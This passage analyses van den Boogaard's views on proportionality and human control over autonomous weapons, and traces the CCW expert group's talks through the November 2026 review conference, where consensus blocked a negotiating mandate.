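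Their alternative has five levels of control. By default, a person would choose each target, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. A person might only have to confirm an attack on a target that people had already selected during planning. A supervisor with a veto might be enough for a system that defends a site or vehicle. The lowest level, at which nobody intervenes after activation, would never qualify as meaningful human control.

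The 2021 chapter by van den Boogaard and Roorda offers one reply to this objection, because it includes decisions made during a weapon's use. If an operator can watch the farmland and recall the weapon, the point of no return moves from the launch to the last moment the weapon can be recalled. An operator who sees the families at nine o'clock can then stop the attack. This reply works only for supervised weapons, and only while the communications link is working.

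Van den Boogaard's thesis offers a better reply for a weapon that nobody can call back after launch. He wanted commanders to be "pretty sure" that an attack would have the effects they expected. Few planners could be that sure about a weapon that spends six hours beside a road civilians use. His test would therefore require the expected harm to be far lower, which would rule out the launch in many populated areas. He would also decide close cases in favour of civilians, which makes the test stricter still.

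On that reading, he and his Italian critics would prohibit many of the same attacks but still disagree about who decides. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions beforehand, whereas van den Boogaard leaves the prediction to a commander and allows for reasonable disagreement. A commander with a weapon ready and a battle going badly may become "pretty sure" too easily. The case for a fixed limit is therefore strongest for long flights over populated areas, where a wrong prediction would be hardest to correct.

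The critics also raise two objections that better predictions cannot remove. The first is that there may be no one who is criminally responsible when a weapon makes an unlawful attack. Roorda replies that humans decide to launch the weapon and are responsible for that decision, though he leaves individual liability to criminal law. The second is that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies, even if it decides correctly. Van den Boogaard mentioned this moral question in 2016, but the proportionality rule does not cover it.

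### How long one judgement can last

The farmland case also raises the question of how many attacks the staff have launched. A commander has to assess proportionality for each attack, so defining "attack" broadly means fewer assessments. Jonathan Kwik, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI in weapons at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a method for setting the limits of a single attack.

The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates it with a commander who activates a weapon twice in one day. At noon the weapon fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. That makes thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik counts five. The institute doesn't explain why, but he relies on closeness in time and space, so the platoon probably counts as one attack and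 each of the tanks on the separate routes as another.

Under Van den Boogaard's thesis, an attacker who counts the advantage of a wider operation must also count its wider harm, which guards against overly broad definitions of an attack. If the six-hour flight is a single attack, the staff must count the families on the road as well as all the tanks. But a valuable tank destroyed at dawn could then offset a much worse strike at nine. Under Kwik's method, the second strike would probably need its own assessment. This limits how much one judgement can cover, which the three levels of command do not do by themselves.

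In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), Craig Martin argues that scholars have paid too little attention to why and how IHL should adapt to autonomous weapons as a method of warfare. He expects AI-operated weapons to have difficulty applying proportionality reliably and predictably in some settings, a more cautious forecast than van den Boogaard's in 2016. Martin doubts that states will prohibit these weapons, so he defends adjustments to IHL that would keep their use within its core principles.

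Van den Boogaard was wary of reopening the proportionality rule, but the draft in his thesis would have added the probability of success to it. For a loitering weapon, that probability falls with every hour in the air. Additional Protocol I sets no limit on how old a commander's assessment may be when the weapon strikes, and a rule setting one could be much narrower than a new definition of proportionality.

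## What has he said about the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

Van den Boogaard assessed the Geneva talks in a personal blog post on 4 March 2024, the day that year's first session opened. He had by then been in the Dutch delegation for about four years. He hoped states could agree on rules for autonomous weapons but doubted that a ban alone would settle much.

### The group and its task

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and five protocols, which deal with particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE LAWS), which is open to all parties. The group works by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision.

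In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). An instrument can be anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as governments that did not. The group was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026, and to finish before the end of 2025 if it could.

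Some states had already submitted a draft protocol in 2022, while others thought it too early to negotiate one. Van den Boogaard suggested that progress suffered because some governments were in no hurry to regulate. He also noted that others seemed to want a blanket ban as soon as possible, which their opponents might never accept.

### Talks without a definition

Van den Boogaard thought the lack of an agreed definition was keeping states from agreements they could have reached. Over the previous year he had seen states that believed they disagreed, but could have found common ground on what to prohibit and regulate if they had been talking about the same systems.

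He did not say which states he meant. One delegate might, for example, call for a ban while thinking of a machine that hunts people through a city, and another might oppose it while thinking of a ship's defences against missiles. Both might accept a ban on the machine and rules for the ship's defences. A definition would not help two governments that have the same weapon in mind and disagree about whether to restrict it.

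### A ban in one sentence

France and Germany proposed the two-tier approach to the group in 2021, and a larger group of states resubmitted it the next year. Under this approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Van den Boogaard expected that states would find it hard to agree on which types to prohibit, and to draft a prohibition that would outlast rapid changes in technology.

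He thought the first tier might shrink to one sentence prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with IHL. Other protocols to the convention are also very short. But this would expressly ban only what IHL already bans, and states would still have to decide how to regulate everything else.

Such a sentence would add very little to the law, because IHL already forbids weapons that attackers cannot direct at a military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is also short, but it bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so engineers can tell from it what not to build. To apply the one-sentence ban, they would first have to settle whether the weapon could ever be lawful, which is what governments are arguing about.

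The sentence would also ban few weapons, because armed forces could use most weapons lawfully somewhere, even if only beneath the high seas. A loitering weapon that would endanger families on a farm road might be lawful over an empty desert, so the ban would not cover it. Only rules about where, when and against what a commander may use the weapon would protect the families.

An explicit ban could still be somewhat useful because governments could cite it when objecting to another state's weapon. But van den Boogaard was right that the harder work is in the second tier.

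### Human control

Van den Boogaard thinks states used the phrase "meaningful human control" mainly as a "lightning conductor". They could not define the weapons, so they tried to define how much control lawful use would require.

But he himself traces the effort to define the phrase to 2013, around the time the talks began, so it can hardly have started as a response to years of failure. The phrase also has a purpose that a definition of the weapons would not serve. Someone who decides to use a weapon has to know enough about it and the area to judge whether the attack will be lawful. His criticism may describe how delegates used the phrase, but it is not a reason to abandon the idea.

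Van den Boogaard did not abandon it either. He argued that, depending on the weapon and the context, people must not delegate some decisions to algorithms. His first example was applying the proportionality rule and taking precautions in a complex, changing environment with civilians present. His second was a self-learning system whose course of action nobody can predict, so nobody can be sure of controlling it.

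By contrast, he found autonomous anti-missile systems in unpopulated areas unproblematic in most cases, partly because people exercise judgement and control long before the launch. He and Roorda made a similar argument in their 2021 chapter.

He doesn't say in the post how recent the human judgement must be where civilians are present. If a judgement made hours before the strike is enough, his first example excludes very little. But he specified a "dynamic" environment, which suggests that a judgement that old may not be enough.

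### The Dutch position

Van den Boogaard listed the Netherlands among the states that support drafting a legally binding instrument, without saying whether he shared that position.

In 2020 the Dutch government asked the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the advisory committee on international law to update their 2015 advice on autonomous weapons. In their report, whose English text is dated April 2022, they urged the government to pursue an explicit ban, in a new protocol, on fully autonomous weapons, over which people have no control. They thought such weapons were already unlawful under existing law.

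For semi-autonomous weapons, which leave room for human control, the two bodies recommended both regulation and investment. They believed the Netherlands needed such weapons for its security. They also wanted meaningful human control to remain the basis for regulation, with people exercising it at every stage from design to use. These were recommendations to the government, not its policy.

Van den Boogaard agreed with the advisers that some decisions need human judgement and that control can begin long before an attack. He was more sceptical of the phrase "meaningful human control" and did not join their call to ban a whole category of weapons. The advisers sorted weapons mainly by whether a person can control them, while he gave more weight to where and how armed forces use them. His approach makes it easier to allow a missile defence system in a desert, but harder to write a short list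 of banned weapons.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He acted for the group as a whole, so his drafts were not statements of Dutch policy. Van den Boogaard's place in the delegation does not mean he wrote them.

At the second session of 2024, In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he built from states' proposals and that the group kept revising. He described the process in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and he also held many informal consultations.

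The wider convention was under strain. In 2025 the regional groups struggled to find anyone to chair the annual meeting of the parties. When the meeting took place that November, delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They still set dates for the expert group's two sessions in 2026.

On 4 September, the last day of the second session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt. The group still adopted its report by consensus that day.

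It included the shared description that van den Boogaard had wanted. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, the description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, with potentially lethal results. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the moment to strike. States had therefore defined the weapons partly by which decisions people do not make, so the question of human control remained.

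The group also agreed on measures to help states comply with IHL. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. They should also be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. In 2015, Roorda had advised commanders to set similar limits on time and area.

States disagreed about what they had achieved on prohibitions. According to the United Nations transcript, France said the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the division between prohibition and regulation. Cuba regretted that the group had lost this division. Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had weakened, and that the group had failed to acknowledge the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil was right, the result fell short even of van den Boogaard's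 one-sentence ban, which would at least have restated existing law.

Brazil also regretted the loss of references to reliability and predictability, which had been in every earlier version of the text. Both qualities are directly relevant to van den Boogaard's example of the self-learning system. In den Bosch noted that the agreed measures to reduce risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement offers some protection against unpredictable weapons but does not ban them.

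The September report also shows that the lack of a definition contributed to the deadlock, but less than van den Boogaard's post suggested. Even after states had a common description, they disagreed about which weapons to prohibit and whether to write binding rules at all.

### Consensus or veto

In 2024 van den Boogaard called the discussions lively and at times very constructive. He welcomed the active participation of many states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He also quoted a much harsher 2022 verdict from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, which accused certain states of "using the consensus principle as a veto to progress".

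The review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 gave the Campaign strong evidence. At its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

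Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document because states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029. A third proposal called for a protocol by 2028.

The last night's drafting shows how the consensus rule worked. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that by two in the morning the majority had already given up a firm commitment to a protocol. The draft now proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

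Supporters of consensus argue that rules need the participation of the countries that build and use the weapons. Singapore told the preparatory meeting in September that a binding instrument without those countries would hardly be effective. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. The consensus rule instead allowed them to stop other states from making rules for themselves within the convention.

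Those states can still negotiate elsewhere, as the supporters of the Ottawa Convention on landmines did. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, and on 29 October one of its committees voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to move to negotiations. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums.

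Van den Boogaard was right that the group could still reach agreement on substance, but the Campaign's judgement about binding rules has proved more accurate than his. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament, in a statement included in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

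As of December 2026 the group has a new two-year mandate, and its task has changed from listing elements to writing the instrument. It will also consider whether states need to codify or develop IHL for these weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027. Its report is due in 2028 and will include a recommendation on whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The group must adopt that report by consensus too.
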